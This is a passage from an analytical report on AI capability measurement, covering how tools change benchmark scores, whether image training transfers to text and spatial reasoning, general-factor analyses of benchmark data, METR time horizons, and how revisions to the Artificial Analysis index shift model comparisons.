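Tools raised every score, by 1.3 to 15.1 points. They helped the newer model less on all six tests, though on GDP.pdf the difference was tiny. On ChartMuseum, for example, Mythos 5 led by 5.2 points without tools and by one point with them. A model that reads charts better has less need to enlarge them and fewer mistakes left to correct.

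On ScreenSpot-Pro, Mythos Preview, the older model, scores higher than Mythos 5 when both have tools. Image resolution probably explains much of this. Anthropic shrank the screenshots to at most 1,568 pixels on the longest side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5, and the average target covers less than 0.1% of the screen. Without tools, Mythos Preview had to find tiny targets in a blurrier image, but the cropping tool let it enlarge the right area. Some of Mythos 5's eight-point lead without tools is therefore probably an access gain from sharper images.

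The gains are largest on GDP.pdf, at about 15 points for both models. Its documents include multi-page tables and figures spread over several reports. A program can search such a file for a word or add up a column, so the tools may have replaced some of the models' reading as well as making it easier.

Tools can also supply knowledge. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, some with images, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. In the run with tools, the model could also summarise its earlier work and continue for up to three million tokens, so the extra 7.9 points may come partly from working longer.

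One model's score with tools is hard to compare with another's score without them. Anthropic lists 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools, so the improvement is 9.5 points. Using Mythos Preview's score without tools, 56.8%, would overstate the improvement as 17.4 points.

### Drawing as a step in reasoning

A person who is stuck on a geometry problem often draws a diagram. To find out whether drawing helps a model in the same way, researchers can run it without a sketch, with a sketch it makes itself, and with a correct sketch that someone supplies. The total benefit then splits into two parts:

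correct sketch − no sketch = (own sketch − no sketch) + (correct sketch − own sketch)

The first bracket is what the model gains from its own drawing, and the second is what it loses by drawing badly. If correct sketches help a lot and the model's own sketches don't, better image output could raise the score without better reasoning. If even correct sketches make no difference, drawing ability isn't what limits the model's score.

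BenchCAD allows part of this comparison. The model receives pictures of a machine part from several angles and writes a program that builds the part as a 3D object. The score is the volume where the built object and the real part overlap, divided by the total volume they cover, so a perfect copy scores 1. Anthropic ran 1,000 of these tasks with and without tools that let the model draw its result and check it before submission.

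| Model | No tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.356 | 0.610 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.379 | 0.650 |

Both models had correct pictures of the target in both runs. With tools, they could also see what their own programs produced, and their scores rose by more than 70%. Without tools, the newer model scored only 0.023 higher than the older one, so being able to look at a draft mattered far more here than a generation of model development.

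The pictures may not explain all of the gain. The tools also show a model when its program crashes and so builds nothing. A test that returned only error messages would show how much of the gain comes from fixing crashes. Ordinary software draws the object, so the picture is always an accurate view of what the program builds. The experiment shows that models can use pictures to check their work, but it doesn't test whether making their own rough sketches would help them think.

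The saved screenshots in Opus 4.7's harness worked more like a correct sketch supplied to the model. In one town, the model walked past the Pokémon Center because it was looking for a red roof and the roof was blue. It later identified the building from a saved screenshot. The LessWrong post describes the screenshots' effect as real but not decisive.

Models can also use writing where a person would draw. In its notes on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each object's position, the direction the player faced and the planned order of moves. These notes served the same purpose as a sketch map, and a picture would have added little because coordinates describe a grid exactly. ARC Prize singled out the notes as more precise and compact than other models' notes.

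Blueprint-Bench 2 tests whether a model can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of the interior, with the rooms in the right places and at the right relative sizes. The model can keep notes and write code to draw the plan. Claude Fable 5 scored 38.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 36.2%, compared with 58.6% for people. Since both models could draw by writing code, their main difficulty was probably working out from the photographs how the rooms connect. Researchers could test this by giving a model the correct connections and having it only draw the plan.

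## Training experiments on whether seeing and drawing improve other abilities

To test for transfer, researchers train matched models with and without images and compare them on tasks that don't need an image. If the rest of the training is the same, any difference in scores is a transfer gain or a transfer loss.

It is hard to add pictures to a model's training while keeping everything else the same. Pictures take up computing power, and they usually come with captions, so adding them also adds an unusual kind of text.

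### Models that lose their images at test time

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements: training and testing with text and images, training and testing with text alone, and training with both but testing with text alone. It covered 27 combinations of nine model designs and three tasks. The tasks were spotting hateful memes, interpreting chest X-rays, and deciding whether a statement fits a photograph (SNLI-VE in the table). The scores are F1, which has a maximum of 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The last row is calculated from the paper's full results.

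| Model and task | Images in training and test | Text only in both | Images in training, text only in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-attention fusion, SNLI-VE | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 |
| BLIP-2, SNLI-VE | 81.7 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| CLIP with mean pooling, SNLI-VE | 76.6 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Average of all 27 combinations | 76.7 | 75.3 | 72.0 |

Given only text, the model trained with images did worse than the text-only model in all 27 combinations, by 0.03 to 15.5 points. Designs that mix text and images more closely generally lost more without an image.

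Most of this deficit probably comes from unfamiliar test inputs rather than a transfer loss. The text-only models had a blank in place of the image throughout training, while the others first received a blank in the test. When the researchers trained the cross-attention model on examples both with and without images, its text-only score on SNLI-VE rose by 13.6 points, which removes most of the 15.5-point deficit. Frontier models train on huge amounts of text without images, so this problem should affect them much less. They are also far larger than the models in this study, some of which pair RoBERTa, an early language model, with a small image network.

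### Replacing the pictures with blanks

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text, in the same order. One model in each pair received the pictures, and the other received a meaningless filler vector in place of each piece of a picture. Both models therefore read the same captions and processed the same number of tokens, which kept computation equal. The method can't show whether more text would have been a better use of the computing power, because the second model used some of it on filler.

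The researchers trained six pairs of models, the largest with 3 billion parameters active for each token. Pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. Prediction error differed by at most 0.13%, and by less than 0.01% on average. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also about the same.

Spatial problems in words were an exception. The researchers tested the models on 15 sets of such problems, with no pictures in the test.

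| Text-only test, largest pair | Trained with pictures | Trained with filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all spatial problems | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Blocksworld towers of 5 to 12 blocks | 16.6% | 13.0% |

This is a transfer gain, much like the hypothetical one with the packing boxes, but it was narrow. Averaged over the training of the largest pair, pictures added about three points each on locating objects and following routes, and five on planning, but almost nothing on geometry, physical common sense or simple spatial relations. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because there was only one pair of each size. The advantage was 3.6 points for the second-smallest pair, about 1.2 for two larger pairs and 4.4 for the largest.

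Model size mattered far more. Without any pictures, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the spatial average from 15.1% to 39.9%. If these results hold for bigger models, then when text scores rise a lot after a developer adds image input, something else probably caused the rise.

### Why other studies find small losses

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, trained models on a fixed amount of ordinary text plus increasing numbers of captioned pictures. Language scores fell slightly. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the captions, which differ from ordinary writing. Wu and colleagues' result fits that explanation, because the drop disappears when both models are trained on the same captions.

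*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models trained on little data. Models given visual input along with the same language data scored 1.9 points higher on a grammar test, averaged over three runs. The uncertainty ranges from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.4, so the visual input may have had no effect. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found that visual data hardly affected text performance.

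Even a real improvement in text prediction may not come from what the pictures show. In another experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, models learned to generate images while they learned language. Images of a single solid colour slightly improved text prediction, although they contain no knowledge about the world. Natural photographs made it slightly worse, probably because they took up more of the model's capacity. Solid colours helped only when text and images had some separate parameters, and made text prediction worse when the two shared all parameters.

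*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) trained language models on scientific documents either as page images or as extracted text. The models trained on page images did better on scientific reasoning benchmarks. Extraction can garble an equation or drop a figure, so these models may have done better because they received more of each document's content. The result is therefore weak evidence that seeing improves reasoning, though training on page images would still be useful to a developer.

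### Visual ability learned from text

Transfer from text to vision is much stronger. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) varied the text used to train language models and found that reasoning skills learned from text carry over to visual tasks. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept the visual training data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Each increase in text improved the model's answers to questions about images, with the largest relative gains on questions that need outside knowledge and on reading text and charts.

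The models with more text also had more training overall, but this can't be the whole explanation. Adding the same number of image-generation tokens instead hardly changed the answers to questions about images.

Training on text also improved image generation, even when the model drew without a written prompt. Part of that benefit must be unrelated to the text's meaning, because the most helpful text was single letters repeated a few times, which can't teach a model what anything looks like.

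These results suggest that when a model gains image input, much of the rise in its visual scores comes from applying reasoning and knowledge it already had from text.

Long text-only training may make models worse at using images, though. With a fixed total of a trillion training tokens, models that started on pictures later did worse on most visual tasks, but they also trained on fewer pictures. In a comparison of larger models with equal amounts of visual data, the one that had pictures from the start averaged 41.4% on visual questions and the one that got them late averaged 40.7%. In a separate experiment, every model got the same amount of training with pictures after a text-only phase, and those with longer text-only phases attended less to the image.

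### Learning to draw and learning to see

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to generate images helps it understand them. It might help, because a model that can draw a bicycle has presumably learned something about how bicycles look. There is fairly consistent evidence that understanding images helps a model draw them.

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding captioning data clearly improved image generation, but adding generation data had little effect on understanding or language. To find the cause, the researchers used computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and removed one concept, such as yellow, from either the drawing examples or the captions and questions, leaving it in the other. If knowledge passes freely between the two tasks, a model trained on questions about yellow cubes should be able to draw them.

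| Concept removed | Can the model draw it after only reading and answering about it? | Can it answer about it after only drawing it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour or shape | No | No |
| Size or spatial relation | Partly | Hardly |
| Number of objects | Partly | Slightly |

When the researchers later taught the models to answer questions about the missing colours and shapes, those that had already drawn them learned faster. Their accuracy during this extra training was on average 13 to 27 points higher than that of models with no earlier training on the concept. A model that had drawn yellow, for example, had apparently learned what it looks like but had not connected that knowledge to answering questions.

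Several other studies found that drawing helps understanding directly. *Pisces* (2025) reports from a small experiment that each ability helped the other, although the model trained on both tasks also used two collections of images while the others used one. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2025) used matched data, and most of its models trained on both tasks beat those trained on one. The benefit depended on the network's design and the balance of the data.

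Whether learning to draw improves understanding seems to depend on what the model draws. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) trained models to turn a photograph into a depth map, which shows how far away everything is, and into an outline of each object. The models then got better at questions about where things are. A depth map nearly answers the question of which object is closer, so practice at drawing one is also practice at answering that question. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that understanding and generation help each other when they need the same knowledge, as with solving geometry problems and drawing geometric diagrams. Ordinary image generation is less closely related to most tests of understanding.

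Tests of finished models suggest the same. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) tested more than 30 models and found that those able to generate images generally scored below the image-reading models they were built from on standard understanding tests. The extra training may have harmed the models for reasons unrelated to drawing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to draw. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarizes the controlled research as showing that learning to understand images helps generation, but more generation training does not reliably help understanding.

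Developers therefore have little reason to expect broad gains from native image output. Meta's researchers compared training mixtures and got the best overall balance with 70% text, 25% image understanding and only 5% image generation.

### Generators that solve visual tasks

Some researchers are more optimistic about generation because image and video generators can solve tasks nobody trained them for. Language models learned to translate and do arithmetic while being trained to predict text. A video model that predicts how a ball rolls through a maze may likewise have to learn that walls are solid.

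Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested this with Veo 3, Google's video generator at the time. They gave it a starting picture and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle along the white path to the green one, and checked the resulting eight-second video. They generated 12 videos for each of 62 kinds of task, and measured seven kinds more carefully. The tasks included outlining objects, predicting whether things float, using tools and completing symmetrical patterns.

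Within ten attempts, Veo 3 found a valid route through 78% of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, and Veo 3 extracted the right number of animals from a picture up to 93% of the time. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size, but it scored below random guessing on rotations and reflections.

Scores over ten attempts make a model look more reliable than it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

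chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A 14% success rate per attempt is enough to reach 78% over repeated attempts. Veo 3's true average per attempt may be higher, because some mazes are easier than others and extra attempts add little on the easy ones. Repeated attempts are useful for mazes, where a short program can pick out a valid route, but less useful when checking an answer is as hard as finding it.

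The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On the symmetry task, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. A language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and it probably solved some tasks itself, such as the Sudoku. When tested on the picture alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation, so Veo probably contributed to those.

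Newer video models are still unreliable. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot. The score for reaching the goal is multiplied by a score for obeying the rules on the way, so a video loses points if a ball rolls through a wall to reach the exit. Seedance 2.0 did best with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one model solved and at least one failed in a trial, so the scores don't represent visual problems in general. Seedance 2.0 scored 72.6 on easy tasks of arranging and selecting objects, but only 33.4 on hard tasks that depend on the order of events.

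Image generators have produced stronger results. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) a little extra training in drawing its answers in a fixed format. For example, it marks every skateboard in a photo by painting it pure yellow. The tuned model slightly outperformed leading specialist systems at judging distances and the angles of surfaces. It also beat them at labelling street scenes, scoring 69.9 against 65.2, though a system trained on that set of scenes reaches 84.2.

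Gabeur and colleagues conclude that learning to generate images teaches general visual skills, much as learning to predict text teaches language skills. Their experiment can't show whether the skills came from image generation, because they gave extra training to Nano Banana Pro, which Google built on Gemini 3 Pro, a model that could already interpret images. A stronger test would give the same extra training to a similar model that had never learned to generate images.

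*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested generators without extra training and allowed one attempt per image. The table compares Nano Banana 2, a related Google model, with the best of the other kinds of system tested.

| Task | Nano Banana 2 | Best other system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlining an object from an indirect description (higher is better) | 70.3 | 62.5 |
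| Outlining objects in manga (higher is better) | 55.4 | 18.0 |
| Judging depth indoors (error, lower is better) | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Counting objects (average error, lower is better) | 7.3 | 4.4 |

These results partly answer the objection about repeated attempts. A single try was enough to beat specialist systems when the task needed reasoning or the pictures were unusual. But the specialists were much better at estimating depth, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answers in text, was better at counting.

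The objection about unevenness is harder to answer. No generator could reliably show the angles of surfaces without extra training, so Gabeur and colleagues' tuning may have taught part of that skill as well as the format. Seedream 4.5 produced no usable outlines, and neither did BAGEL or OmniGen2, two models built for both image understanding and image generation. Evidently, a model can generate images without having general visual skill, though some of the best generators have a good deal of it.

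### The limit of scale

These matched training experiments used fairly small models. The largest pair from Wu and colleagues has 3 billion parameters active for each token, and Meta's largest models have about 1.5 billion active out of 13.5 billion in total. Frontier models may have more than a trillion parameters in total. Developers rarely publish a matched comparison at that size, probably because they would have to pay for a second very expensive training run and reveal details of the first.

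Small experiments could understate or overstate how much images would help larger models. Larger models have more capacity for both text and images, so the two may compete less. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* raises the possibility that a very large model could use image generation as an internal simulator for reasoning about physics, which would be a much broader benefit than any measured so far. But a model trained on far more text may already have learned from it whatever spatial knowledge images would add.

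Wu and colleagues report the only clear trend with scale. The advantage of seeing the picture when predicting captions and other text that accompanies images grew about 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in computing power. The advantage on text-only spatial problems rose and fell from one model size to the next, so it can't support a forecast for frontier models.

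## Statistics across benchmarks: one general ability or several

Dozens of frontier models have been tested on the same benchmarks, so their published scores can be compared. If the models with the best text scores also score best on images and computer use, one ability may explain all of these results. Researchers test this by looking for a general factor, a single number per model that predicts its scores on many benchmarks.

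### Extracting a general factor

The table below shows four hypothetical models and three benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Vision | General score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 15 | 10 | −30 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 50 | −10 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 70 | +10 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 70 | +30 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

The usual method is principal component analysis. It first subtracts each benchmark's average from the models' scores, which puts model D 35 points above average in maths, 35 in coding and 20 in vision. It then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of these differences that captures the most variation between models. With these numbers the best weights are equal, so a model's general score is the average of its three differences, which is 30 for D.

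The squares of all twelve differences add up to 6,600. If every difference is replaced by the model's general score, the squares add up to 6,000, so the first component explains 91% of the variation. Models A and D are five points better at maths and coding than their general scores predict, and ten points worse at vision. For B and C it is the other way round. This contrast between text and visual strength is the second component, and it explains the remaining 9%.

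Models that are better at maths and coding tend to be better at vision here, so vision mostly follows the general factor. The exception is C and D, which have the same vision score although D is 30 points ahead on everything else. If vision were unrelated to the other abilities, it would have almost no weight in the first component and would form a separate component.

A general score can also rise when only one ability has improved. Suppose better image input raises D's vision score from 70 to 90 and changes nothing else. With the same weights and averages, D's general score rises from 30 to about 37. Only the separate columns show that its maths and coding have not improved.

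### Epoch AI's two components

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applies this method to real scores. The data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

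Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of the weight in that component. The science test GPQA Diamond has the largest weight, followed by a programming test and a maths contest. The computer-use test OSWorld and the video test VideoMME are not among the twelve. Visual and computer-use scores may follow the general factor less closely than science and programming scores do, or too few models may have taken those tests to reveal a close relationship. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are.

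The second component is more relevant to modality gaps. Seven benchmarks account for over 80% of its weight.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
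| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component does better on the first four benchmarks than its general level predicts, and worse on the last three. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude; the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI compared the component with those found in random data of the same shape and called it "borderline significant". All later components looked like noise.

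OSWorld and VideoMME have opposite signs on this component, although both usually require a model to interpret images, so visual input doesn't behave like a single ability. OSWorld groups with office work and factory building, which require long sequences of actions. This fits Qian and XLANG Lab's finding that computer-use agents fail more often because of bad planning and poor checking than because they click in the wrong place. But the component mainly separates two companies' models, so it may reflect what Anthropic and OpenAI trained for in 2024 and 2025 more than which abilities naturally go together.

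Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

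That weakness has since disappeared. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0%. Anthropic may have worked on maths specifically, as the contingent view predicts, or maths may have improved along with the model's other abilities.

A jump in computer-use performance is a sign that the model has improved at most things if the deep view is right, but it may only show that the developer trained the model on computer use if the contingent view is right. The matched training experiments suggest something in between, since training on text helped vision a great deal but training on pictures did little for text.

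### How closely the benchmarks agree

A later Epoch AI analysis compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks give the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so agreement was only slightly weaker across categories. Because these are medians, one visual test could still agree with the others much less.

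A wide range of release dates inflates these correlations because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, but the correlation would be far weaker within a single school year. A better test of whether vision follows general capability would compare models released within a few months of each other.

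The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a different calculation from principal component analysis. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's expected score to its position on one common scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope · (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty. The fit can estimate an index for a model tested on only some of the benchmarks, and the others have no direct effect on that index. A text-only model is therefore not penalised for being unable to process the VideoMME clips, and its index can be high despite several modality gaps. Epoch AI notes that specialised models, by contrast, may receive a low index even if they are very capable in their own field.

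The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that the index measures a tendency to score highly across benchmarks, on a scale whose intervals depend on modelling assumptions. A five-point rise near the top of the scale may not be the same improvement as a five-point rise near the bottom. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Epoch AI has said that it would like its long-run measures to cover more subjects outside programming and mathematics.

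### Time horizons for different kinds of task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software, to see whether other abilities show the same trend.

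| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, maths contests, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Video understanding | Not meaningful | Not estimated |

Poor vision can't fully explain the short horizons in computer use. It probably contributed, since METR cites a finding by OSWorld's developers that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, a set of browser tasks in which models received the page as text, so something else about operating software must also have been hard.

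The measure doesn't suit every modality, as results on video show. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large increase in length. METR suspected that long irrelevant stretches were hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with notes on which parts of each video mattered. The length of the relevant parts made no clear difference either. A question about a long video may take only two or three steps to answer.

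The estimates for computer use are rough. METR's model assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

odds of success = e^(β · log₂(h / t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how fast the odds of success fall as t increases. If t equals h, the odds are even. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it borrowed a β of about 0.6 from its software tasks. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

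Suppose for simplicity that every OSWorld task takes a person two minutes, which is about the median. A model that passed 40% of them, about the best result in 2025, would have a horizon of 75 seconds. A model that passed 86%, as Claude Fable 5 did in August 2026, would have a horizon of 16 minutes. With a β of 0.3 instead, the second horizon would be more than two hours, so results on two-minute tasks are very weak evidence of how long a job a strong model can handle.

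OSWorld 2.0 gives a better estimate because its median task takes 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 5 completed 31% of the tasks in one listed run and 44% in another. If β is 0.6 and every task is treated as 1.6 hours long, these scores imply a horizon of roughly 40 to 75 minutes. In 2025, METR's figures implied one to four minutes for the best computer-use agents. If both estimates are about right, the horizon has doubled every three to five months.

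In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newest tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is some 20 to 40 times the rough estimate for computer use. The two figures come from different models and different rules for success, so the true ratio could be quite different, but computer use probably still lags far behind.

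METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons for economically valuable work are likely to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon of 27 hours on these tasks therefore doesn't mean a model can do three days of office work on a screen.

The growth rates may be similar because one general ability raises both kinds of score. The similarity could also result from developers investing heavily in software and computer use at the same time. Self-driving improved much more slowly, which counts against a single ability, although Tesla's system is a separate product and not a language model that has learned to drive.

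### GPT-6 Astra and an index that barely moved

A composite index can stay almost the same while a model changes a great deal. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, and includes the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Test | What it requires | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
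| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | Nine benchmarks combined | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows across several apps | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locating items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OpenScore String Quartets | Reading printed music | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work with typed commands | 22.4% | 64.6% |
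| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |

One explanation is that GPT-6 Astra gained abilities separate from general capability, such as finding a tiny icon on a screen. The other is that the index leaves out much of what improved.

The list of benchmarks in the index supports the second explanation. The largest weights in version 4.1 are 20% for GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks), 16% for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a terminal), 14% for a simulated banking helpdesk and 12% for Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rest covers science, programming, factual knowledge and long documents. Artificial Analysis confirms that the minor update to 4.1.1 kept the same benchmarks. The index does not include AutomationBench, ScreenSpot-Pro or FrontierMath, so even perfect scores on all three would not have raised a model's index score.

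The first explanation can account for at most part of the table. ScreenSpot-Pro and the music test depend on vision, and GPT-6 Astra may have gained specific visual skills that help with them. FrontierMath tests mathematics, which nearly everyone would count as part of general capability, and it has a positive weight in Epoch AI's first component. AutomationBench resembles computer use but doesn't require the model to look at a screen, because the model sends structured requests to apps such as Gmail and Salesforce.

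### What happened when the index changed

Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within a week of GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, so the same two models can be compared on different sets of tests. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, added long office projects (AA-Briefcase) and questions about professional documents (GDP.pdf), and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it. The next version added AutomationBench and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench.

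| Index version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| 4.2 | Not given | Not given | 4 |
| 4.3 | 47 | 53 | 6 |

The same two models went from a virtual tie to a six-point difference. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for version 4.3, and its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives many of the score changes. Multiplying each change by its weight shows roughly where the six points came from.

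| Part of version 4.3 | Change from Sol to Astra | Weight | Effect on index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding false answers | Hallucination rate down from 92% to 51% | 5% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 39.9% to 59.1% | 10% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | Up about 90 Elo points | 15% | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 60% to 68.5% | 5% | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 27% to 31% | 10% | +0.4 |
| Factual accuracy | Up 4 points | 10% | +0.4 |

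Elo points are ratings from head-to-head comparisons. The AA-Briefcase figure assumes Artificial Analysis's current conversion, in which 2,000 Elo points span the whole scale. The listed effects add up to 5.9, so changes on the remaining tests must roughly cancel out. Most of the difference comes from fewer false answers and better work in a terminal. Models can view images in AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, but even if vision explained the gains on both tests, it would account for only about one point of the difference.

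The omission of some tests only partly explains the 0.3-point difference in the older version. That version already included the measures of false answers and factual accuracy, at weights of 4% and 8%. Improvements on these added about two points, so the other tests together must have taken away about 1.7. One of them was GDPval-AA v2, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped work too early. Version 4.2 halved that test's weight to 10%, which also helped GPT-6 Astra.

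A difference of 0.3 is too small to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), and 60.9 in OpenAI's September table, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed the models that grade the answers and updated the banking test. Rankings can also change between versions, as when Claude Fable 5.1 was 4.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1 but level with it on version 4.3.

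### Scoring rules and reasoning effort

OpenAI reports a gain of 23 points on AutomationBench, while Artificial Analysis reports about 8.5, probably mainly because Artificial Analysis gives partial credit. It credits a model for each objective completed but scores the whole task zero if the model breaks a rule. Artificial Analysis also reports the share of workflows completed in full, and its figure for GPT-6 Astra, 41.6%, is close to OpenAI's 41.4%. Much as with OSWorld 2.0, a moderate rise in partial-credit scores can accompany a far larger relative rise in finished tasks.

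In either case, the benchmarks' weights limit the effect on the index. At a weight of 5%, OpenAI's 23-point gain would add only 1.2 points. If AutomationBench, ScreenSpot-Pro and FrontierMath Tier 4 each had that weight, OpenAI's gains on all three would add a total of 2.7 points.

The comparison also depends on how much the models reason before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists version 4.3 scores at each reasoning setting.

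| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 | 45 | 17 |
| Low | 34 | 46 | 12 |
| Medium | 39 | 50 | 11 |
| High | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| Maximum | 47 | 53 | 6 |

GPT-6 Astra's advantage is almost three times as large without reasoning as at maximum effort. Headline scores normally use maximum effort, so they understate this improvement by a lot. The model gains on nine or ten mostly text-based tests at every setting, which is hard to explain as a narrow improvement in vision or computer use.

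### Which modalities an index can register

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current index, version 5.0.1, as "primarily text-based". The index excludes speech, and Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning separately. If a developer added audio input to a text model, the access gain and the specific gain would not affect the index. Any rise would have to come from transfer or from other changes the developer made at the same time.

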